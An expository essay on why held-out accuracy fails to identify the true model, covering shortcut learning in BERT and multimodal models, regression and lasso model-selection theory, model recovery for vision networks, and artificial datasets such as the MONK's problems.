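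In the second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from scratch. They then trained each copy further, with 20 different seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers tested them on sentences that mentioned someone by profession and another person, with a pronoun whose referent could be determined from grammar and meaning alone. For each profession, they measured how much changing the pronoun's gender shifted a model's answer, and compared this with the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Some models therefore relied on occupational stereotypes much more than others, and accuracy was not a useful guide to which ones did.

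McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a larger effect. They trained 100 models from the same copy of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

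A second test included sentence pairs for which it is wrong to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so even the best models had hardly mastered the difference between subject and object. Across the whole category of pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The models behaved fairly consistently in the other five categories, so the standard test left only one aspect of their behaviour undetermined.

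*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work that divided the same 100 models into those that made some use of syntax and those that mostly matched words. The two groups occupied separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good parameter values separated by worse ones. Small chance differences early in training can apparently lead a model into one basin or the other.

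In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial task, turning statements into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the same result on every question in the training and held-out sets.

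With every mixture of training data and every one of 50 seeds, the models scored 100% on the held-out questions. On sentences that separate the rules, all the runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%, and the others kept switching back and forth. With certain mixtures, the same data led to 100% with some seeds and 0% with others. The choice of training data also affected which rule the models learned. They practised repeating statements as well as forming questions, and when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, none of the 50 models learned the English rule.

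More recent studies suggest that the seed often matters less than this. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions with three seeds each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by only 0.061 on average. Three seeds could easily miss an uncommon outcome, but these results suggest that not every skill is as unstable as BERT's handling of swapped subjects and objects.

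### Searching for alternatives on purpose

Changing the random seed reveals an alternative rule only if training happens to find one. Teney and colleagues searched for alternatives deliberately in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They trained several models together on the same data and penalised any two that were sensitive to the same changes in an input. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images, such as changes to isolated pixels.

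In one experiment, each image was a collage of four tiles showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. During training, any one of the tiles was enough to determine the label. Ordinary training produced a network that used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% when only that tile matched the label, and about 50% when only one of the others did. Among eight models trained with the penalties and then trained a little further, one scored 91% from the house number, one scored 81% from the clothing and one scored 67% from the vehicle. These figures are close to the scores of the same kind of network when the researchers trained it specifically for each tile.

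The collages are an imperfect example of equally accurate models, because vehicles are much harder for a small network to recognise than handwritten digits. Another experiment, on yes-or-no questions about photographs, is a better example. Teney and colleagues obtained three models that gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image.

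They also applied the method to the tumour images in Camelyon17, retraining only the last layer of an existing network. With ordinary training, changing the seed for this layer made almost no difference, so comparing only seeds would have made the layer look well determined by the data. With the penalties, accuracy at new hospitals varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy at the training hospitals. After some refinement, the best models reached 82.5% on the final set of hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, but selecting them required labelled images from the new hospitals.

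### Current models and missing images

Few people can afford to train a leading model 50 times, so researchers usually test whether current models rely on shortcuts by removing or altering part of the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from six widely used tests of visual understanding. When the researchers left out the images without saying so, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average and often described the missing images in detail.

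Part of that accuracy is luck, since random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, almost a third of the accuracy of a model that normally scores 80%. A correct answer without the image also does not prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) accounts for guessing in a test of 14 models on questions that combine text, pictures and sound. The models scored between 9 and 23 percentage points above chance with text alone, compared with about 45 to 55 points with all three. Text shortcuts therefore explain a minority of their success on that test.

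A shortcut can be enough for a top score. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could answer enough of the questions from their wording and the way people had constructed the test, without seeing or diagnosing any X-rays.

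*UniMod* (2026) shows how training can make a model depend on text even when it also receives images. On a glaucoma dataset with both scans and text, a model trained only on the text predicted the diagnosis better than one trained only on the scans. When a combined model was trained on both, its loss fell to 0.026 while the loss for its image part stayed at 0.774. The text was enough to bring the overall loss down, so training did little to make the image part useful.

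A model can also score well while giving unstable answers. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six leading models on six medical tests, reports that models often answered correctly without key inputs and changed their answers after trivial edits to the prompt.

### Would a better test set be enough?

To a large extent, these are faults of particular datasets that a better test set would expose. McCoy and colleagues discovered the differences between their models by using a better test. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals were enough to rank the models there almost perfectly. A hospital considering a diagnostic model can therefore learn a lot from a modest number of its own scans.

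Designers can also remove shortcuts once they know about them. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests of whether a model can tell that a question about an image has no answer in that image. In two parts of one existing test, a probe given only the question text separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting options or using standard phrases. On a new test built to avoid such clues, the same kind of probe was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

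*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes that before releasing a test, its designers train a text-only model on some of the questions and see how well it answers the rest. After VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, was revised using this method, the score of a model without access to the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

The same paper shows that such a check can miss questions a model can answer without the images. On MMMU, a test that requires a lot of academic knowledge, the text-only model learned little from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, presumably because it had already learned a good deal about the subjects. Asking a model to guess also misses some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing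 and asked for its best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image.

Some shortcuts would exist even in a well-sampled dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes cues that come from careless sampling from cues that exist in the world. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds, the collection is faulty. But waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a random sample of bird photographs would let a model use the background. Whether that is a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. If they wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the right cue.

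A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes inputs on which they disagree. If a cue always predicts the correct label in the data source, someone has to think of the cue and create examples where it doesn't, so cues nobody has thought of go untested.

Passing one improved test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next. Teney and colleagues found that the best models for one set of new hospitals were usually not the best for another. In the earlier count, fixing the labels on 10,000 more strings reduces the number of functions that fit from 2^1,038,576 to 2^1,028,576. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that networks would never learn most of those functions, so a test only has to exclude the rules that training is likely to produce. But identifying those rules requires evidence about how training works, which a model's accuracy does not provide.

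## Whether the most accurate model is the true one

Suppose investigators did have such evidence and could list every rule that training might produce, including the true one. They would then only have to identify the true rule from the held-out scores. Even in this case, the easiest one for accuracy, the method can fail in two ways. The true model may not be the best predictor when investigators have to fit it to limited data, or its advantage may be too small to show in the scores.

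Most of the exact results come from regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of choosing a label. The candidate models are formulas with coefficients estimated from data. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) defines the true model as the smallest candidate that contains the function underlying the data. The word "smallest" matters because a formula with extra, useless variables also contains that function, with the extra coefficients set to zero.

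### Why leaving out a real cause can improve prediction

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which is meant to represent causes, from predictive modelling, which is used to forecast new cases. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of noise, which no model can remove; squared bias, which comes from using the wrong formula; and variance, which comes from estimating the coefficients from a sample. People who want an explanation try to remove the bias, but forecasters need only a small total error, so they may do better with a wrong formula that has less variance.

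A case with two causes shows how this happens. Let

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + noise,

where the noise has variance σ², and x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r with each other. An analyst has n examples and can fit either the true formula or a shorter one that leaves out x₂.

Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, x₁ can stand in for part of x₂. We can write x₂ = r·x₁ + u, where u is the part that x₁ cannot predict and has variance 1 − r². Substituting this gives y = (a + br)·x₁ + b·u + noise. The best the short formula can do is to use the coefficient a + br, and it then misses b·u, which adds b²(1 − r²) to its squared error. On the other side, each coefficient that the analyst estimates adds σ²/n on average. The totals are

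true formula: σ² + 2σ²/n

short formula: σ² + σ²/n + b²(1 − r²).

The short formula therefore predicts better when b²(1 − r²) is less than σ²/n, or equivalently when

n·b²·(1 − r²) < σ².

This calculation averages over the inputs the analyst used for fitting, and fresh inputs change the totals slightly. It agrees with a more general inequality that Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, which covers any number of omitted variables.

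With n = 50, b = 0.1, r = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the left side is 50 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.095. This is far below 1, so leaving out x₂ reduces the expected squared error, which is about 1.022 for the short formula and 1.040 for the true one. If b, r and σ² stay the same, the true formula has the lower expected error only once there are about 527 examples.

The standard error of the estimate of b is σ/√(n(1 − r²)), so the inequality means that omission helps exactly when the true b is smaller than this standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.32, more than three times b, so estimating b would mostly add noise to the forecast.

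With 50 examples, the short formula is more accurate than the true one even if a distribution shift removes the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The short formula's error rises to about 1.038, but the true formula's rises to about 1.21, because the correlated training data determined its two coefficients so poorly. The sample size at which the true formula becomes more accurate is again about 527. Knowing the right variables is therefore not much use until there are enough data to estimate their effects. However, more data will never correct the short formula's coefficient on x₁, which tends to a + 0.9b instead of a.

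Shmueli lists the conditions that favour omission: noisy data, small effects, highly correlated predictors and small samples. She also gives an example from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. A team from AT&T found that a film's actors and director carried real information about the ratings, but adding them did not improve a well-tuned model that used other people's ratings.

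Prediction can still help researchers find explanations. Shmueli, much like Breiman, thinks an explanatory model that predicts far worse than the best available predictor is probably missing a lot. But she objects to inferring that a model is truer because it predicts better.

The same thing happens with more complicated candidates. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated series of numbers in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous k values plus noise. They fitted formulas using 1 to 15 previous values and calculated each formula's expected error on new data. When the true k was 3, the formula with three values predicted best at every sample size from 100 to 3,000. When the true k was 10, the true formula was best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations but not with 100 or 500. In another simulation, where no candidate matched the process exactly, the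 best number of previous values to use kept increasing with the sample size.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a model chosen for prediction may be "simply the lucky winner among a few close competitors". Such a model is fine for forecasting, because the competitors predict about equally well, but it is a poor basis for saying which variables matter.

### Why leave-one-out keeps useless variables

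With enough data, then, the true formula predicts best if it is on the list of candidates and not too large. But an analyst may still be unable to tell which formula is the true one.

Analysts with little data often use cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the held-out set. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst fits the model to all the examples but one, predicts that one, repeats this for every example and averages the errors. Jun Shao proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993) that when this method is used to choose among linear regressions, its probability of selecting the model with the best predictive ability does not approach 1 as the number of examples grows.

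When leave-one-out chooses the wrong formula, it nearly always chooses one with too many variables. A formula that omits a variable with a real effect has a bias that stays the same size as n grows, so leave-one-out eventually detects it. A formula with one useless variable has no bias, and its only disadvantage is the error added by estimating one more coefficient, σ²/n, which shrinks as n grows. The random error in the comparison between the two scores also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the disadvantage never becomes large relative to the random error.

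Shao cites a result that lets us calculate the size of the problem. In large samples, leave-one-out behaves like the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits its training data and adds 2 points for each coefficient. A useless variable improves the fit by a random amount that averages 1 point. About 16% of the time, the improvement exceeds 2 points and the variable is kept, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. With ten useless variables, uncorrelated with one another, the chance of keeping at least one is about 82%.

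Shao's remedy is to hold out nearly all the data for validation. The held-out share must approach 100% as n grows, while the number of examples used for fitting also keeps growing. An analyst might fit on 1,000 examples out of 10,000, and on about 32,000 out of a million. This works because fitting on fewer examples makes each useless coefficient add more prediction error, and validating on more examples makes the comparison more precise. The article calls the result "a somewhat shocking discovery", since it is the opposite of leaving out one example at a time. The small fitting sets are used only to choose the formula, which the analyst can then refit to all the data.

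In an extensive simulation, Breiman and Spector (1992) had already found that leaving out 20% of the data at a time was better than leave-one-out, both for choosing among regressions and for estimating their error. But a fixed share of 20% does not approach 100%, so it does not meet Shao's condition.

### The best penalty for prediction is too small

With thousands of variables, nobody can compare every possible subset. Many analysts instead use the lasso, which fits all the variables at once by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A larger λ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero, and the variables with nonzero coefficients are the ones selected. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which estimates which value would predict new data best.

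Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that this ideal value can select the wrong variables. In their simple example, the target has correlation s with one variable and is unrelated to all the others, which are also unrelated to each other. As the number of examples and variables grows, the probability that the prediction-optimal λ selects that one variable and no others goes to zero. This would happen even if the analyst knew the best λ for prediction, so errors in cross-validation are not the cause.

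The reason is that one penalty has two jobs. It has to be large enough to hold every useless coefficient at zero, but it also shrinks the useful coefficient below its correct value s. Suppose s = 0.5, and the smallest λ that excludes all the useless variables shrinks the useful coefficient to 0.4. Now lower λ a little, so that the useful coefficient rises by δ and one useless variable enters with a coefficient of δ. The expected squared error changes by

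−2(0.5 − 0.4)δ + 2δ².

For δ = 0.05 this is −0.005, an improvement. Correcting the useful coefficient improves the lasso's predictions more than including the useless one harms them, so the best predictor includes a variable unrelated to the target.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that a penalty larger than the prediction-optimal one can recover the right variables with probability approaching 1, even when there are many more variables than examples. Their assumptions are fairly demanding: few variables matter, those that do have effects above a minimum size, and the useless variables do not resemble the useful ones too closely. An analyst who wants the right variables therefore has to deliberately give up some predictive accuracy, and cannot tell from the held-out score how much to give up.

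### Can one method do both?

*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) showed that, in one precise sense, no single method can both find the true model and predict as well as possible. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, resembles AIC but adds a penalty of ln n per coefficient instead of 2, where n is the sample size. Because the penalty grows with n, the chance of keeping a useless variable goes to zero, and BIC selects the true model with probability approaching 1. AIC does not, but its worst-case prediction error shrinks at the best possible rate. Yang proved that any method that selects the true model with probability approaching 1 cannot achieve that rate.

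Kim (2017) gives the proof for the simplest case, a choice between y = α + noise and y = α + βx + noise. If β is zero, a method that finds the true model must almost never keep x, so the evidence required to keep x must get stronger as n grows. Some values of β are then too small to produce that evidence but large enough to matter for prediction.

For example, let n = 10,000, with x and the noise both having variance 1. BIC keeps x only if the estimate of β is larger than about 0.030. If β is really 0.015, BIC drops x about 94% of the time. Dropping x adds β², or 0.00023, to the squared error, whereas estimating β would have added about 0.0001, so dropping x adds 2.3 times as much error. With a million examples and β again at half the threshold, it adds about 3.5 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, though very slowly. Yang also showed that Bayesian averaging over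 the candidate models does not avoid the conflict.

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, accept the theorem but think it shows little. The proof requires β to shrink as n grows, just fast enough to stay below the method's threshold. They call such cases extreme, "even pathological", and show that a method can have both properties once we exclude them. If β is slightly above the threshold, the method finds it almost every time.

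Their objection is fair for one fixed process and an ever-growing dataset, since collecting more data does not shrink effects in nature. But an analyst has a single dataset of a given size, and for every size the conflict occurs over some range of effects. With 10,000 examples in the case above, that range is about 0.01 to 0.03. The analyst usually does not know whether an effect lies within it. The practical harm is small, though, because the errors in question are a few ten-thousandths of the noise.

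### What is known for classification

The theorems of 1993, 2005 and 2006 concern linear regression scored by squared error, so they do not automatically apply to a classifier scored by accuracy. The decomposition of expected error into a sum of noise, squared bias and variance is also specific to squared error.

Yang's *Comparing Learning Methods for Classification* (2006) gives conditions under which cross-validation favours the better of two classification methods with probability approaching 1. These conditions are easier to meet than Shao's, since the validation set does not have to make up nearly all the data and in some situations can be a vanishing share of it. This is probably because the gap between two general learning methods is often much larger, and so easier to detect, than the gap between two regression formulas that differ only by one useless variable.

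The most accurate classifier may be the best one to use, but it need not be the true model, even with unlimited data. Under squared error, unlimited data does identify the true regression function, at least on inputs that occur, but under accuracy it may not, because accuracy doesn't measure most of what a model predicts.

### What accuracy discards and log loss keeps

Many classifiers compute a probability for each label and then choose the most probable one. With two labels, they choose label 1 whenever its probability is above 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

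Suppose that two yes-or-no causes, A and B, affect whether a patient has a disease. The probability of disease is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.4 with B alone, 0.6 with A alone and 0.9 with both. B raises the risk by 30 percentage points in every patient but never moves it across 0.5, so a model that ignores B gives the same labels as the true model.

Log loss is a score that uses the model's probabilities. For each example, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, and lower is better. A model that gave that label a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. Here are the long-run scores of three models of the disease.

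| Model | Probability of disease (neither, B, A, both) | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 75% | 0.499 |
| Ignores B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Ignores B and is overconfident | 0.01, 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 75% | 1.159 |

No amount of held-out data would separate these models by accuracy. Log loss separates them because its long-run average is lowest only when a model gives the true probabilities for every input that occurs.

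The difference matters when someone uses a threshold other than 0.5. If missing a case does four times as much harm as a false alarm, doctors should treat anyone whose probability is above 0.2. Using the true model, they would treat everyone except the patients with neither cause, but using the model that ignores B, they would treat everybody, and the average harm per patient would be a third higher. Shmueli points out more generally that labels, probabilities and rankings call for different measures, and that a model can be poor at labels but adequate at rankings. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argues that comparisons of classifiers often leave out important aspects of real problems, so the apparent superiority of the more sophisticated ones may be an illusion.

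Log loss still depends on the source of the data. In the bit-string example, a model that copies bit 3 with 98% confidence has a log loss of 0.098, while one that follows the true rule with 95% confidence has 0.199. The shortcut again scores better, and by a clearer margin. Log loss also doesn't measure how a model behaves on inputs that never occur, or how it arrives at its probabilities. Nor does it remove the problem of limited data. AIC measures fit by log loss on the training data and adds a penalty of 2 points per coefficient, because estimating more coefficients makes predictions worse. Leaving out a small real cause can therefore improve predictions under log loss too.

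### Testing whether the best predictor is the right model

The theorems describe simple formulas, but much of the current interest is in neural networks. Cognitive scientists, for instance, compare networks as models of human vision, and they often assume that the network that best predicts people's responses also has the most human-like internal workings. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this assumption with model recovery, which means they simulated data from one candidate network and checked whether the evaluation identified that network as the source.

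The starting point was THINGS odd-one-out, a collection of 4.7 million human judgements. In each trial, a person saw three photographs from a set of 1,854 and chose the one that least belonged with the other two. A network's internal activations can be used to make the same choice. The two photographs with the most similar activations form a pair, and the third is the odd one out.

Networks predict people's choices better if researchers first fit a linear transformation, a table of numbers that reweights and mixes the network's features to match human choices. For a layer with 1,000 units, the full table has a million entries. Avitan and Golan fitted such a table for each of 20 vision networks that differed in design and training. Several then predicted people's choices nearly as well as the disagreement between people allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest. Researchers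 therefore could not tell from accuracy on the human data which network was most like a person.

Avitan and Golan ran simulations in which the right answer was known. They used one fitted network as a stand-in for human participants and drew random responses from its probabilities. They adjusted the randomness to match that of real people, whose choices agree with the majority of other participants about 68% of the time. Then they discarded the fitted table and fitted all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the responses, to the simulated data. The test succeeded if the network that had generated the data was also the one that best predicted responses to photographs not used in the fitting.

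They did this with each of the 20 networks as the generator and 30 random samples of trials per generator, or 600 simulations for each dataset size. The 18 sizes ranged from 50 to 4.2 million training trials. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time.

With a few thousand trials, the best predictor was the true network in less than 20% of simulations. With 100,000 trials, which Avitan and Golan describe as a typical small experiment, it was the true network in less than half. The rate levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million trials, and near 70% when they added ten more networks to the list. Trying to identify only the true network's kind of training or type of architecture was little more successful. With the longer list, the best predictor had the same kind of training as the true network in only 73.7% of simulations and the same type of architecture in 70.3%.

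The true network is not guaranteed to be the most accurate. Some table reproduces its responses exactly, but that table has to be estimated from limited, noisy responses. Networks with more units might also have had an advantage because their tables were larger, but recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features.

The errors were also systematic. One network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, often ranked first on data that another network had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves.

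Avitan and Golan then looked at how much fitting had changed each network's geometry, the pattern of distances between photographs in its features. When a network's geometry had to change a lot to match human choices, another network more often predicted its data better than it did, and it was also worse at predicting data from other networks. Recovery was also worse when the generating network's fitted features varied along many independent dimensions.

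The fitting method helps explain this, because it penalises changes to the features other than a change in their overall scale. All the simulated responses resembled human choices, because every generator had first been fitted to them. A network that was already close to human choices therefore needed only a small adjustment, while the true network might need a large one that was hard to recover given the data and the penalty. The short formula in the two-variable regression predicts better for a similar reason, since it is wrong but easier to estimate. Scoring the networks by accuracy may also contribute to the failure, because it ignores the probabilities they give to the three choices.

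Less fitting makes it easier to identify the right network, but it also makes predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan tried no fitting, then one adjustable weight per feature, then a narrow table with ten columns, and then the full table. At each step the networks predicted human choices better, but it became harder to tell which network had generated the simulated choices. This is because fitting makes the networks' answers more alike, removing differences that could have identified the right one. A researcher who chose the method with the best predictive accuracy would therefore choose the full table, the method that is worst at identifying the right network.

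The exact percentages depend on which 20 networks were compared, and the study covers one behavioural task. Avitan and Golan do not claim that the trade-off is as severe for recordings of brain activity. A success rate of nearly 80% is also far above the 5% expected by chance, so with millions of trials a win is evidence for a network. But the simulations were easier than real research in one important respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, while none of the networks a cognitive scientist compares is a human visual system.

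Avitan and Golan recommend running this kind of recovery test before interpreting a comparison, and setting tighter limits on how much fitting can alter a network. They also suggest choosing photographs on which the candidate models disagree, instead of drawing more at random.

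## What artificial datasets with known rules can and cannot show

Avitan and Golan generated the responses themselves, so they could count how often the best predictor was the wrong network. Anyone who writes the program that produces a dataset has the same advantage. They can compare the rule a model has learned with the true rule, as well as checking its answers. They can change one cue while keeping everything else the same. If there are few possible inputs, they can test every one, so they won't miss rare exceptions.

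Artificial datasets with known rules include logic puzzles, simulated factory measurements, taxi routes through a known city, planetary orbits, images with known latent factors, and labels that follow a secret rule.

### The MONK's problems

In 1991, researchers at a summer school in Belgium compared 19 learning methods on three small artificial tasks. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) published the results in *The MONK's Problems*. Each method was run by an advocate, often its inventor, so none suffered from careless use. *The Monk's Problems* (1992), the description that accompanies the data, calls this the first international comparison of learning algorithms.

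Each input is a robot with six attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Head shape | round, square, octagon |
| Body shape | round, square, octagon |
| Smiling | yes, no |
| Holding | sword, balloon, flag |
| Jacket colour | red, yellow, green, blue |
| Wearing a tie | yes, no |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 possible robots. In each problem, a stated rule says which robots belong to a class:

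- Problem 1: the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red.
- Problem 2: exactly two of the six attributes have their first value (round, round, yes, sword, red, yes).
- Problem 3: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not an octagon.

The organisers drew three training sets at random, with 124, 169 and 122 robots, and gave six robots in the third set the wrong label. They then tested every method on all 432 robots, including those used for training, with correct labels. A score of 100% means that a method agrees with the labelling rule on every robot, so we can learn more about structure from this score than from held-out accuracy, which excludes the training robots.

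Scores below 100% are harder to interpret, as the second problem shows. The number of robots depends on how many attributes have their first value:

| Attributes with their first value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 24 | 92 | 142 | 113 | 49 | 11 | 1 |

Only 142 robots belong to the class, so a program that always answers "no" scores 67.1%. ID3, a standard method for building decision trees, scored 67.9%. Other wrong rules score much higher. "Exactly two, or at least five" is wrong about 12 robots and scores 97.2%. "The count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4" is wrong only about the robot with all six first values, and scores 99.8%. If a tester had held out 100 of the 432 robots at random, the test set would have had a 77% chance of leaving out that robot, in which case the rule would have scored 100%.

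One of the real programs, AQ17-HCI, scored 93.1% on this problem. It used ten rules built from dozens of intermediate attributes it had constructed, and none of them referred to a count. AQ17-DCI, from the same research group and trained on the same robots, scored 100% with the rule that exactly two attributes have their first value. It found this short rule because its creators had included "how many attributes have a given value" in its default list of features to try. Neural networks also scored 100%, which shows that their answers matched the rule's for every robot, but not how they computed those answers.

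On the third problem, a program called AQ17-FCLS scored 97.2% with a wrong rule. The rule accepted any robot whose jacket was not blue and whose body was not an octagon, but left out the part of the true rule about green jackets and swords. The score was still high because the missing part matters for only 12 robots. A random training set of 122 would contain three or four of those on average, fewer than the six robots with wrong labels. The program's creators had allowed it a 10% error rate in training because this gave better results than the other settings they tried, so it could treat a real part of the rule as noise. Another program, AQ14-NT, filtered out noisy examples and still recovered the complete rule.

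### Changing one thing at a time

A known generator also lets researchers put two cues in conflict. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*. A cellular automaton builds an image row by row from a starting row of cells, using a fixed rule that sets each new cell based on the cell above it and that cell's neighbours. The researchers trained three older image networks to tell these images from copies with shuffled pixels.

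They then filled the left part of each image using one rule and the right part using another, so that either part was enough for a correct answer. The accuracy of one network, GoogleNet, mostly matched what they expected for the easier rule, whichever side it was on and however much of the image it covered. When both rules were moderately hard, the network did worse than it would have with the easier one alone.

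The experiment by Lei and colleagues supports the claim that the networks preferred the easier of two valid cues, which is narrower than their conclusion that such networks inevitably learn shortcuts. It also doesn't show that the networks learned either automaton's rule. Shuffling destroys all relationships between neighbouring pixels, so a network could succeed by detecting that some relationship exists. Images from a second, similar automaton would have been a better comparison than shuffled ones.

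Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) used artificial data in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* to isolate the effect of the number of columns in a table. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples and asked it to label further rows without tools. On real datasets, it did worse as the number of columns grew, but wide tables may also differ from narrow ones in other ways. The researchers therefore turned simple artificial problems with two columns into tables of 4 to 64 columns, where each column was a random mixture of the original two. The extra columns added no information or difficulty. Eight standard methods did as well as before or better, while the language model got rapidly worse.

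They also found that a language model had memorised two classic datasets, on irises and breast cancer, which is a reason to generate new data instead of using famous datasets. They removed every example of one class from each table and asked the model to label the missing examples. A method that learns only from the table must score zero, because it has never seen that class's label. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly. The MONK's data have been public for more than thirty years, so a language model may have memorised them too.

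### Scoring the learned rule itself

When a model produces an explicit rule, we can compare its conditions with those of the true rule. *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2021) does this for decision mining, which tries to work out from an organisation's records how it decides what to do with each case. The paper uses simulated data on 2,000 machined workpieces with three measurements each. A piece passes if all three measurements lie between the lower and upper limits specified in its drawing, so the true rule has six conditions, each comparing a measurement with a limit.

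They used two scores besides accuracy. Recall is the share of the true rule's conditions that the learned rule contains. Precision is the share of the learned rule's conditions that belong to the true rule.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic decision tree | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| BranchMiner | 98.7% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Extended decision tree | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The basic tree could compare a measurement only with a constant. For example, it accepted pieces whose first measurement was between 19.5 and 80.5 when the drawing's limits were 20 and 80. Because the measurements were whole numbers, this separated good pieces from bad ones perfectly. But none of the tree's conditions used a limit from the drawing, so it scored zero for both precision and recall. If a new drawing set the limits at 25 and 60, the tree would still accept a piece that measured 75.

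The zeros make the tree look worse than it was, because it used the right measurements and almost the right numbers, and these scores give no partial credit. The constants could be right every time only if the limits hardly varied between workpieces, in which case a learner could not distinguish "at most 80" from "at most the upper limit" from the data. The extended tree found the intended conditions because it was given comparisons between pairs of variables as extra inputs, much as AQ17-DCI was given a count. If the simulation had included drawings with different limits, accuracy alone would have revealed that the basic tree had not learned the intended conditions.

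Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma also tried real records of loan applications, for which nobody had written down the true rule. They assumed that one condition for acceptance was an offer at least as large as the amount requested. The extended tree, which included this condition, was 73% accurate, while the basic tree, which did not, was 72% accurate. Precision and recall for these records measure agreement with the researchers' informed guess about the rule.

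Many true rules are lists of alternative rules, any one of which is enough. For these, researchers count whole rules. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) did so for two tasks in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. The first was to decide from a final tic-tac-toe board whether × had won, which takes eight rules, one for each winning line. The second was the second MONK's problem, in which exactly two of six attributes must have their first value. Without counting attributes, a rule list needs 15 rules to express this condition, one for each pair of attributes, and each rule must also require that the other four attributes do not have their first value.

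They compared their method, the Neural Logic Network, with decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and with RRL, a rule learner that adds up weighted votes from many small rules. They measured predictions by the F1 score, which combines the share of class members a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right.

| Task | Method | F1 | Rules learned (average) | True rules found |
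|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (8 true rules) | Neural Logic Network | 100% | 8.0 | 100% |
| | RRL | 100% | 313.6 | 75% |
| | Decision diagram | 83.9% | 29.8 | 0% |
| Second MONK's problem (15 true rules) | Neural Logic Network | 79.2% | 18.6 | 53.3% |
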